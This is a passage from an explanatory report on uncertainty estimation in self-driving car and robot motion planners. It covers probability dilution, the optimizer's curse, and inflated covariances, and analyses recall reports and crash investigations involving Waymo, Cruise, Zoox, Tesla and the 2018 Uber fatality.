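Underconfidence can make a car drive too slowly or stop it from moving at all. Suppose a car has to pass 1.2 metres from a pedestrian at the kerb, with the same 1% limit. The plan is acceptable while the spread of the pedestrian's position stays below 52 centimetres. If the spread is 20 centimetres now and grows by 20 centimetres per second, it reaches 52 centimetres after 1.6 seconds. A car that must always be able to stop within that time, braking at 3 metres per second squared, can drive at no more than 17 km/h. If the software estimates both the spread and its growth at twice their true values, the time falls to 0.3 seconds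 and the speed to 3 km/h. If it estimates them at three times their true values, the spread starts at 60 centimetres and the car can't move.

Xu and colleagues point out that the clearance required by a chance constraint can exceed the width of the road. Their software therefore calculates the collision probability before it plans a path. If the probability is above 1%, the software marks off the area that the other vehicle will sweep through and plans within the part of the lane before that area. The planner always has a solution, though it may be to wait.

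But the software uses only the other driver's most likely intention. If a driver has an 80% chance of turning away and a 20% chance of crossing the car's path, the calculation leaves out the 20%. Xu and colleagues say that when two intentions are almost equally likely, the position estimate becomes more uncertain and the software more cautious. This helps less when the split is 80 to 20, and the omitted 20% is still far above the 1% limit.

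A car can also stand still without any fixed limit. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that keeps planning but never takes a step, because waiting a moment longer always has a slightly lower penalty. Suppose that going carries a risk penalty of 0.5, and that waiting a tenth of a second carries a time penalty of 0.01. The car waits, and it makes the same choice at every later comparison. After a minute it has accumulated 6 units of time penalty and still faces the 0.5 penalty for going.

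Trautman and Krause argue, though, that predictive uncertainty has "little to do" with freezing. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) supports this with a thought experiment in which the planner is given everyone's exact future path. Each extra person takes up some of a fixed area, so the best remaining path gets worse without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty only adds to the problem. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block the way even if they are willing to step aside, because the planner doesn't predict that they will. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

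Trautman's solution is to predict all the paths together, treating the robot as one of the people. The software multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that falls to between 0.01 and 0.1 if two people would be in the same place. The most likely combinations are then those in which everybody moves over a little. Assuming that people will always give way to the robot would be dangerous, so new observations can override the expectation of cooperation if somebody keeps walking toward it. In 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, a planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version.

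People on foot can step aside more easily than cars can, so these results may not carry over to traffic in lanes. But merging into a dense queue does depend on somebody making room. A car that freezes there doesn't necessarily have spreads that are too wide, and narrowing them could make it overconfident everywhere else and still leave it stuck.

### Probability dilution

Beyond a certain point, a larger spread lowers the estimated risk. Suppose, in one dimension, that a collision happens if the other vehicle comes within 1 metre of the car's position, and that the software expects it to miss by 3 metres. With a Gaussian error, the collision probability is

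P = Φ(−2/σ) − Φ(−4/σ)

The table compares this with an expected direct hit and with the one-sided formula.

| Spread | Expected miss of 3 m | Expected direct hit | One-sided formula, miss of 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.003% | 95% | 0.003% |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 68% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 16% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 m | 7.6% | 8.0% | 42% |
| 100 m | 0.8% | 0.8% | 49% |

As the distribution widens, the probability inside the collision zone first rises, peaking at about 16% when the spread is 2.9 metres. It then falls as more of the distribution lies beyond the zone on both sides, an effect called probability dilution. At a spread of 100 metres, the software calculates the same 0.8% whether the predicted position is centred on a miss or a direct hit. One-sided formulas, like the one Xu and colleagues use, can't produce dilution because their collision zone has no far edge.

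The term "false confidence" comes from spaceflight, where operators have to decide whether to move a satellite out of another object's way. Satellites are metres across, but the errors in their predicted paths are often hundreds of metres. If the spread of these errors is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the calculated chance of a miss is at least 99.5%, even when they are heading straight for each other. Aerospace researchers had noticed this effect and proposed various fixes before Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) set out to explain the problem, which they call false confidence, in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*.

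A very low limit doesn't solve the problem. One NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this limit would flag an impending head-on collision 91% of the time when the spread is ten times the combined radius, 65% of the time when it is twenty times, and never when it is more than about 34 times. To keep the detection rate constant, an operator would need a different limit for every encounter.

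Positions on a road are much less uncertain, but planners for cars and robots also use much higher limits. Suppose two cars collide when their centres come within 2.5 metres of each other, and the uncertainty in their relative position has the same spread, σ, in every direction. The calculated collision probability is highest when the cars' expected positions coincide, where it equals 1 − e^(−2.5² / 2σ²). If the spread is above 3.7 metres, even this maximum is below 20%, the limit that both Tolksdorf and colleagues and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues used. A planner with this limit would accept driving straight at the other car's expected position. Such spreads are realistic for predictions far into the future. The simple predictor that Long and colleagues tested had a spread of about 11 metres at six seconds, if its errors were roughly Gaussian.

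Dilution can make a safety margin dangerous. If the true spread is 3 metres and a cautious engineer multiplies it by ten, the estimated probability in the one-dimensional example falls from 16% to 2.6%.

When the large spread is genuine, the diluted figure is less clearly wrong. If the software knows only that a vehicle is somewhere within a few hundred metres, 0.8% may be well calibrated, because few such encounters end in a collision. Balch and colleagues object that this treats ignorance of an object's position as if it were movement. A stronger push in a random direction from a broken thruster would make a satellite more likely to leave a collision course, but recalculating its path from worse data doesn't move the satellite.

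Balch and colleagues also prove that whenever software expresses what it has inferred as a continuous probability distribution, some false statement is almost certain to receive a high probability. An example is the statement that the true value lies outside a given region, when the region contains the true value but is so small that nearly all the probability falls outside it. Many such statements don't matter, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check each application for ones that do. In collision avoidance, the false statement that matters is that the two objects will miss each other.

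When its data is poor, a car can often get better data by slowing down and looking again, as a driver does when a van blocks the view. But a row of the risk table doesn't record how good the data is, so a probability of 0.8% produces the same penalty whether the sensors have a clear view or almost none.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Now suppose the planner compares ten ways of changing lanes, each with a true risk cost of 8, the patent's figure when the car is going straight. The estimates are right on average, with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen plan appears to have a risk cost of

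8 − 1.54 × 3 = 3.4

With three plans the average would be 5.5, and with thirty it would be 1.9, so comparing more plans makes the chosen plan look safer even though nothing on the road has changed.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this effect in decision analysis, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. If the options are equally good, choosing any of them does no harm until the planner compares its estimate with something else, as in the patent's rule. Suppose each of the ten lane changes has a true risk cost of 21. The correct score is 30 − 21 = 9, which is below the threshold of 10, so the car should stay where it is. A single estimate would wrongly pass the threshold 37% of the time, and with ten plans at least one would pass 99% of the time.

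A limit on collision probability has the same weakness. If each unsafe plan has a 5% chance of being wrongly estimated as below the limit, and the planner checks 100 such plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is also 99%.

The bias shrinks when the plans really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options, because an error in the original simulation had made the effect look too small. The table converts these results to risk costs with errors that have a standard deviation of 3.

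| True risk costs | Planner picks the safest | Average understatement of the chosen plan's risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | no difference | 2.6 |
| 5, 8, 11 | 73% | 1.6 |
| 2, 8, 14 | 92% | 0.6 |

Errors that all plans share don't contribute to the bias either. If the sensors have missed a motorcycle that threatens every path equally, all ten estimates are too low by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. When half of the error variance in the ten-plan example is shared, the chosen plan appears to have a risk cost of 4.7 instead of 3.4. Many of a real planner's candidates are small variations on the same path and share much of their error, so the bias is smaller than it would be with the same number of independent estimates.

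The problem is worse when the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose ten plans have the same true risk. Nine have estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the tenth passes a partly hidden driveway and has a standard deviation of 6. The planner would choose the tenth about 40% of the time, instead of the 10% expected with equal errors, so it would favor the plan with the least reliable estimate.

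### Deliberately wrong uncertainties in a crowded corridor

Serfling and colleagues tested how a planner behaves when the uncertainties it receives are wrong. They simulated a small wheeled robot driving 36 metres down a featureless corridor, 6 metres wide, at up to 1 metre per second. Pedestrians crossed its path or walked along the corridor, and reacted to the robot as they would to any other object. Twenty times a second, the planner sampled 400 possible movements over the next two seconds. It estimated each movement's collision probability from the uncertainty in the pedestrians' predicted positions and in the robot's own position, which comes from its localization software.

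In the densest of three scenes, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs with the default settings. It reached its goal in 50% of runs with a planner that ignored uncertainty in the robot's position, and in 48% with a standard planner without collision probabilities.

Serfling and colleagues then made the prediction and the localization either overconfident or underconfident, and ran each setting at least 100 times. These are the results for the densest scene. Contact means that the robot's centre came within 80 centimetres of a pedestrian's.

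| Prediction | Localization | Runs that reached the goal | Average speed | Average predicted risk | Time steps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.82% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.31% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.06% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.83% |

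When prediction and localization were both overconfident, contact was more than 50 times as common as predicted. Underconfident prediction with overconfident localization gave the highest success rate, but the average trip took 57 seconds instead of 47. Serfling and colleagues call this the freezing robot phenomenon, although the robot mostly slowed down rather than stopped and still finished 95% of its runs.

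In the last row, where the localization was also underconfident, the robot sped up, its predicted risk halved and its success rate fell by 28 percentage points, even though the added underconfidence should have made it more cautious. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, which they say occurs when both uncertainties are too large.

Part of the evidence fits this explanation. Switching to underconfident localization lowered the predicted risk under both prediction settings in all three scenes, and contact became more common in the two denser scenes. But the success rate in the densest scene fell even further, by 40 points, when the prediction was overconfident. The combination of two inflated uncertainties can't explain that drop.

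The way they inflated the localization uncertainty suggests another explanation. They raised the motion noise settings of the localization software, which tracks many guesses about where the robot is. These settings control how far the guesses spread out after each movement, so they can change the position estimate as well as its reported uncertainty. In a corridor without landmarks, the robot's position estimate may have been worse. A cleaner test would enlarge only the covariance that the planner receives.

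The averages for speed, predicted risk and contact also cover only the runs that reached the goal, so they leave out about a third of the runs in the last row and more than half in the second. If the robot failed most often in difficult encounters, the contact figures for these settings are too low. Leaving out slow, difficult runs could also explain part of the higher speed in the last row.

Predicted risk was too low in every setting, including those with underconfident inputs, probably partly because the planner uses too small a collision area. It counts a collision only within an 80-centimetre square centred on the robot, which excludes a pedestrian 60 centimetres straight ahead. The area that counts as contact in the results is about three times as large. The paper is also inconsistent about the planner's limit. One formula sets it at a collision probability of 5%, but under another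 the planner rejects a movement only above 95%. At 95%, the limit would almost never apply, and dilution could affect the robot only through the penalty that the planner adds for risk.

The experiment shows that inflating uncertainties isn't a dependable safety margin, since inflating one raised the success rate and inflating the other lowered it. It doesn't establish that dilution was the cause.

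### Doubts about what an object is

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) changed only the covariance that the planner received. They mainly asked whether a car drives better if its software passes on uncertainty about an object's class. They compared two predictors built on the same design. Trajectron++ uses each road user's movements, while HAICU also receives class probabilities, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian.

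The planner keeps the car out of a region that has a chosen probability of containing the other vehicle, plus a margin for the size of both vehicles. This region always grows with the spread, so probability dilution can't occur. Shah and colleagues tested the system in nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded traffic, where the other vehicles reacted to the car. When the planner looked eight seconds ahead, its overall score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. At three seconds, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64.

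These results are weak evidence that class uncertainty helps. The nuPlan data contain no class uncertainty, so HAICU's main advantage didn't apply during the driving test. Any benefit must have come from its training on other data. HAICU's expected calibration error on nuPlan was also no lower than that of Trajectron++.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution, which they measure mainly by log loss, matters more for planning than the accuracy of the predicted position. The comparison between the two learned predictors fits this conclusion. But Shah and colleagues also tested a simple rule that assumes constant velocity and a fixed small spread. It had by far the worst log loss of the three predictors, yet the car scored 0.70 and 0.72 with it, better than with Trajectron++ on both horizons.

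They then multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from a quarter to five. A factor of five makes the spread about 2.2 times as large. Progress compares how far the car travels along the route with how far a human driver does, and time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its current velocity.

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU score | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | Trajectron++ score |
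|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.35 s | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.19 s | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.83 s | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.83 s | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.37 s | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.04 s | 0.47 |

With HAICU, smaller covariances let the car make more progress but reduced the time to collision, as one would expect if the original covariances were cautious. Larger covariances also reduced the time to collision, so they didn't make the car safer. They lowered the score and hardly changed progress. The standard errors are large, at about 0.04 for the HAICU scores and 0.7 seconds for time to collision, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

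One possible reason a larger safety region wouldn't make the car safer is that it forces the car into detours and late swerves. Trautman warns that highly evasive paths can be dangerous in themselves. Shah and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so this explanation is a guess.

### How timid driving endangers other people

Braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a driver is following at the same speed 1.5 seconds behind, or about 21 metres. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 12 metres, which leaves the driver 33 metres to stop in. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². They need almost 35 metres, so they hit the car at about 18 km/h. If the car had braked at 3 m/s², the driver would have had 53 metres.

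A planner can account for this danger only if it assigns a risk to braking itself. Suppose 2% of hard stops lead to a rear-end collision, which the patent gives a magnitude of 10,000. Each hard stop then has a penalty of 200. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, so braking hard is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of hitting one by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the software estimates that probability at 1% when it is really 0.01%, the car brakes hard and accepts a penalty of 200 to avoid one of 10.

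If the table assigns no harm to stopping, the car will brake for any risk, and more caution about pedestrians will always look like an improvement. The resulting harm appears in crashes involving other road users, which an engineer who counted only the pedestrians the car hit would miss.

The effects of slow driving are less sudden. A driver stuck behind a creeping car may pull out to overtake it, which puts oncoming traffic at risk, and people waiting to cross can't tell whether the car is giving way. In the corridor experiment, Serfling and colleagues also measured how strongly the robot's presence pushed pedestrians off course, added up over the trip. The slowest setting had the highest total in all three scenes. In the densest scene it was 341, compared with 276 when both uncertainty estimates were overconfident. Much of the difference arose because longer trips kept the robot among people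 for more time.

It is hard to measure how much timid driving adds to real crash rates. Many of the crashes in the Los Angeles Times' count happened while the Waymo was stopped, but any driver would stop at a red light or in a queue. To identify the needless stops, an investigator would have to know what the software estimated at the time and whether the danger was real.

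## Estimation errors in recalls and crash investigations

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The company usually corrects the defect with a software update, often before it files the report. A recall covers every vehicle running the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 3,871 in June 2026.

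The reports describe failures in words and give none of the planner's probabilities or magnitudes. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave no cause there in any of the recalls below. Any information they disclosed about the cause is in their descriptions of the defect.

Companies file these reports only after something has gone wrong, so the reports can't be used to calculate error rates. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 99% to each of a million predictions, and 990,000 of them are right. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but any crashes that result from wrong predictions will come from the other 10,000. An engineer who studied only those crashes would find that the predictor had been wrong every time despite its 99% confidence. Recalls also miss most errors that did no harm because another driver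 braked, and most manoeuvres that a car didn't attempt because of excessive caution.

### Misjudged harm

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car had some damage, and there were no injuries. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company lists four conditions that had to occur together:

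- The pole was within the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would cause, which would make it a kind of risk magnitude. If so, the planner could have been certain that the car would touch the pole and still have accepted the path. In the patent's example, a 100% chance of hitting an object of magnitude 5 would only lower the lane change's score from 22 to 17, and the car would still change lanes. If the object had a magnitude of 5,000, like the truck, a 0.24% chance of hitting it would be enough to keep the car in its lane.

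The fourth condition shows how such an error can stay hidden. If a rubbish bin had stood beside the pole, the car might have steered around the bin and so avoided the pole too. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard road edges to the map. Waymo doesn't say whether the new software gives poles a higher damage score or avoids them regardless of their score.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit them. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chooses the car's response to a collision based partly on the impact's location and "perceived severity". It wrongly classified this impact as a lateral collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

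Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But if a person is on the ground in front of the car, pulling over can cause much worse injuries than staying put. Cruise doesn't say how severe the software thought the collision was, so the only error it confirms is that the software misidentified the type of collision. Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and says the car would have remained stationary with the update.

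### Wrong predictions of movement

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and caused no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the company's software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". It doesn't say what the software predicted, but one possibility is that the software expected the pickup to swing back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally would.

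Waymo calls such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. But the two collisions were not independent, because once one car had misjudged the pickup, another with the same software was likely to do the same. Waymo corrected the error with a software update, which all 444 vehicles had received by 12 January 2024.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus that had pulled out from a stop in front of it. The car's software detected both halves of the bus at first, but then the rear half hid the front half and the bus slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software wrongly calculated that the hidden half was still moving forward and that the rear half would follow it, so the car braked too late.

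This looks like overconfidence, although Cruise gives no probabilities. The longer the front half was hidden, the less certain the software should have been about its speed. Cruise introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so any trips behind articulated buses before that release provided no evidence about the fault. The company updated all 300 units two days after the crash.

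On 8 April 2025, a passenger car in Las Vegas edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The other driver stopped to give way, and the two vehicles collided without injuries. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 miles per hour.

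Zoox can't show from one collision that its probabilities were too high. It would need to know how often drivers who edged out in the same way went on to enter the lane. The limit of 40 miles per hour, which Zoox confirmed with simulation and analysis, probably reflects braking distance more than prediction. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 29 metres from 45. The software may have made the same wrong predictions at lower speeds, where the car still had time to stop. Zoox resumed driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds two days after the crash, and had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

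In another Cruise crash, a wrong prediction may still have led to a reasonable decision. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across a junction as a vehicle approached at about 40 miles per hour in a right-turn and bus lane with a limit of 25. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the car's path, so the car braked hard. The vehicle went straight and hit the car's right rear side. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) says the software had to choose between "two different risk scenarios" and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision.

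Suppose, using the patent's magnitudes, that a collision has a magnitude of 10,000 if the car stops and the other vehicle goes straight, and 20,000 if the car keeps going and the other vehicle turns right. If no other collisions are possible, stopping has the lower risk penalty whenever the chance of a right turn is above one third. The software would therefore stop whether it estimated that chance at 90% or 60%. So the crash doesn't establish that the decision was wrong given the information the software could have had, although Cruise says its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

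Cruise also reports that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, a denominator that these filings rarely include. If the turns were independent and equally risky, the 95% upper bound on the collision risk is about 1 in 26,000 per turn. But most of the turns probably involved no speeding vehicle in the wrong lane, so the bound is weak evidence of how well the software handled that situation. After the crash, Cruise disabled these left turns across its 80-vehicle fleet, and it gradually restored them after the update.

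### Hazards given the wrong priority

A change in how a car's software makes predictions can expose a bad rule elsewhere in the software. Waymo designed its cars not to block priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In autumn 2025, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had determined that the cars might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule was older, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

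Waymo's remedy ranks waiting for the bus above getting out of its way. This is more robust than improving the prediction alone, because the car should wait even if it really is blocking the bus. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the problem.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports no injuries. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed.

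The software may have underestimated the probability that the water was too deep, or given too little weight to the consequences if it was. It may also have reduced speed in proportion to the estimated risk, which is enough for a shallow puddle but doesn't keep the car out of deep water. Waymo doesn't say which of these happened.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It did not change the software's estimates. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it.

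Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed freeway construction zones. The first version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is dated 17 June, and the company revised it on 2 July. In both versions, Waymo explains that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

The "and/or" doesn't specify how often each error occurred, but the list of incidents narrows it down. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo uses "and/or" to describe the errors in these incidents. Wrong priorities could therefore explain at most seven of the thirteen incidents, unless they also contributed to the Phoenix incidents and Waymo didn't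 mention it.

The two versions differ in the remedy. In June, Waymo promised only better software and additional operating procedures. In the July version, Waymo lists three changes to how the cars deal with construction zones:

| Change to the software | Likely effect in a risk calculation |
|---|---|
| Recognises construction zones better | Corrects the probability that the car is entering one |
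| Gives construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards | Corrects their weight relative to those hazards |
| Slows down when the car may be in one | Reduces the harm if the first two changes fail |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since Waymo doesn't describe its planner in these terms. The third change is useful because it doesn't require the software's estimate to be certain. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

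Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis whose software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. An undetected hazard, like an event missing from the patent's table, adds nothing to the risk cost, so changing its priority would not help.

### Needless braking

Excess caution appears in official records mainly when someone rear-ends the car. NHTSA has closed investigations into sudden braking by Cruise, Zoox and Tesla vehicles, but it counted different things in each.

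| Company | What NHTSA counted | Number | Crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Hard-braking events | 7,632 | 10 | 4 |
| Zoox | Collisions involving hard braking | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tesla | Reports of unexpected slowing | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

The Cruise count, from NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), includes justified braking, because NHTSA selected events by measures such as the rate of deceleration. It therefore doesn't measure how often Cruise's software braked without a good reason. The ten crashes are about 0.13% of the hard-braking events. Multiplying that rate by the patent's magnitude of 10,000 for being hit from behind gives a penalty of about 13 for an average hard stop. But the risk may be close to zero on an empty road and far above 0.13% with a motorcycle a few metres behind the car.

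Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and gives three possible reasons for unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the car could react to a risk ahead that wasn't real. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. NHTSA still asked Cruise to file a recall to close the investigation. Cruise reported that updates to perception, prediction and planning had greatly reduced the problem.

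Two Zoox test vehicles were in similar crashes in April 2024 after different errors. In Las Vegas, a vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another vehicle and moved across its lane. Zoox says the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle. This description suggests that the software was reacting to the motorcycle, so its incorrect prediction may have helped cause the collision.

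All four collisions in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the collisions were not severe, but it recalled 258 vehicles. It had already updated the software, and it reported no further cases of either problem after 28 April 2024.

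Tesla's cars generated far more reports but no known crashes. NHTSA had 354 complaints of unexpected braking when it opened its investigation, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The software assists a human driver, who can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, and drivers typically did. They usually reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of them. Losing 15 miles per hour over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, less than half that of the emergency stop in the earlier rear-end collision example.

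In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. But complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so their number partly reflects publicity, and the 25,900 reports can't be converted into a rate of false alarms.

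NHTSA is also investigating the startup Avride, whose cars it suspects of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agency cited 16 crashes, including some in which Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. Inappropriate assertiveness could occur because the software underestimated a collision's probability or magnitude, or because it never detected an object. The agency had not established a cause when it opened the investigation.

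### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with an operator at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained detailed records from Uber, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a much fuller account than a recall report, including how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

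| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
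| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

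A predictor that had kept her past positions could have detected that she was moving steadily across the road, however it classified her. The NTSB's recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when it first classified her as a bicycle. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even with both limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been enough to avoid the crash.

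The software did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not warn her when the delay began. After that second, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and set a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

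Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, within both of its limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. Without the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. On the German injury risk curve, the risk of death is about 22% at 39 miles per hour, 13% at 35 and 1% at 17. These rough calculations ignore any mechanical delay in the brakes, but they suggest that the limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay.

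Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's design relied on the operator to prevent the kind of collision that its software could not.

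Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier crash in which one hit a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that many trips without such a crash would show only that the chance of one was below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. They would show even less about the risk to people crossing outside a crosswalk, since the cars may rarely have encountered such people.

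The records show why Uber might have worried about braking too much. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking. After the fatal crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

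## Decision rules that allow for doubtful estimates

Several alternatives to the patent's rule are meant to allow for doubt about the estimates. Some replace each number with a range, some omit magnitudes, and some omit explicit probabilities. All of them still need numbers that someone has to estimate or choose, and most make the car drive more slowly or prevent some useful moves.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

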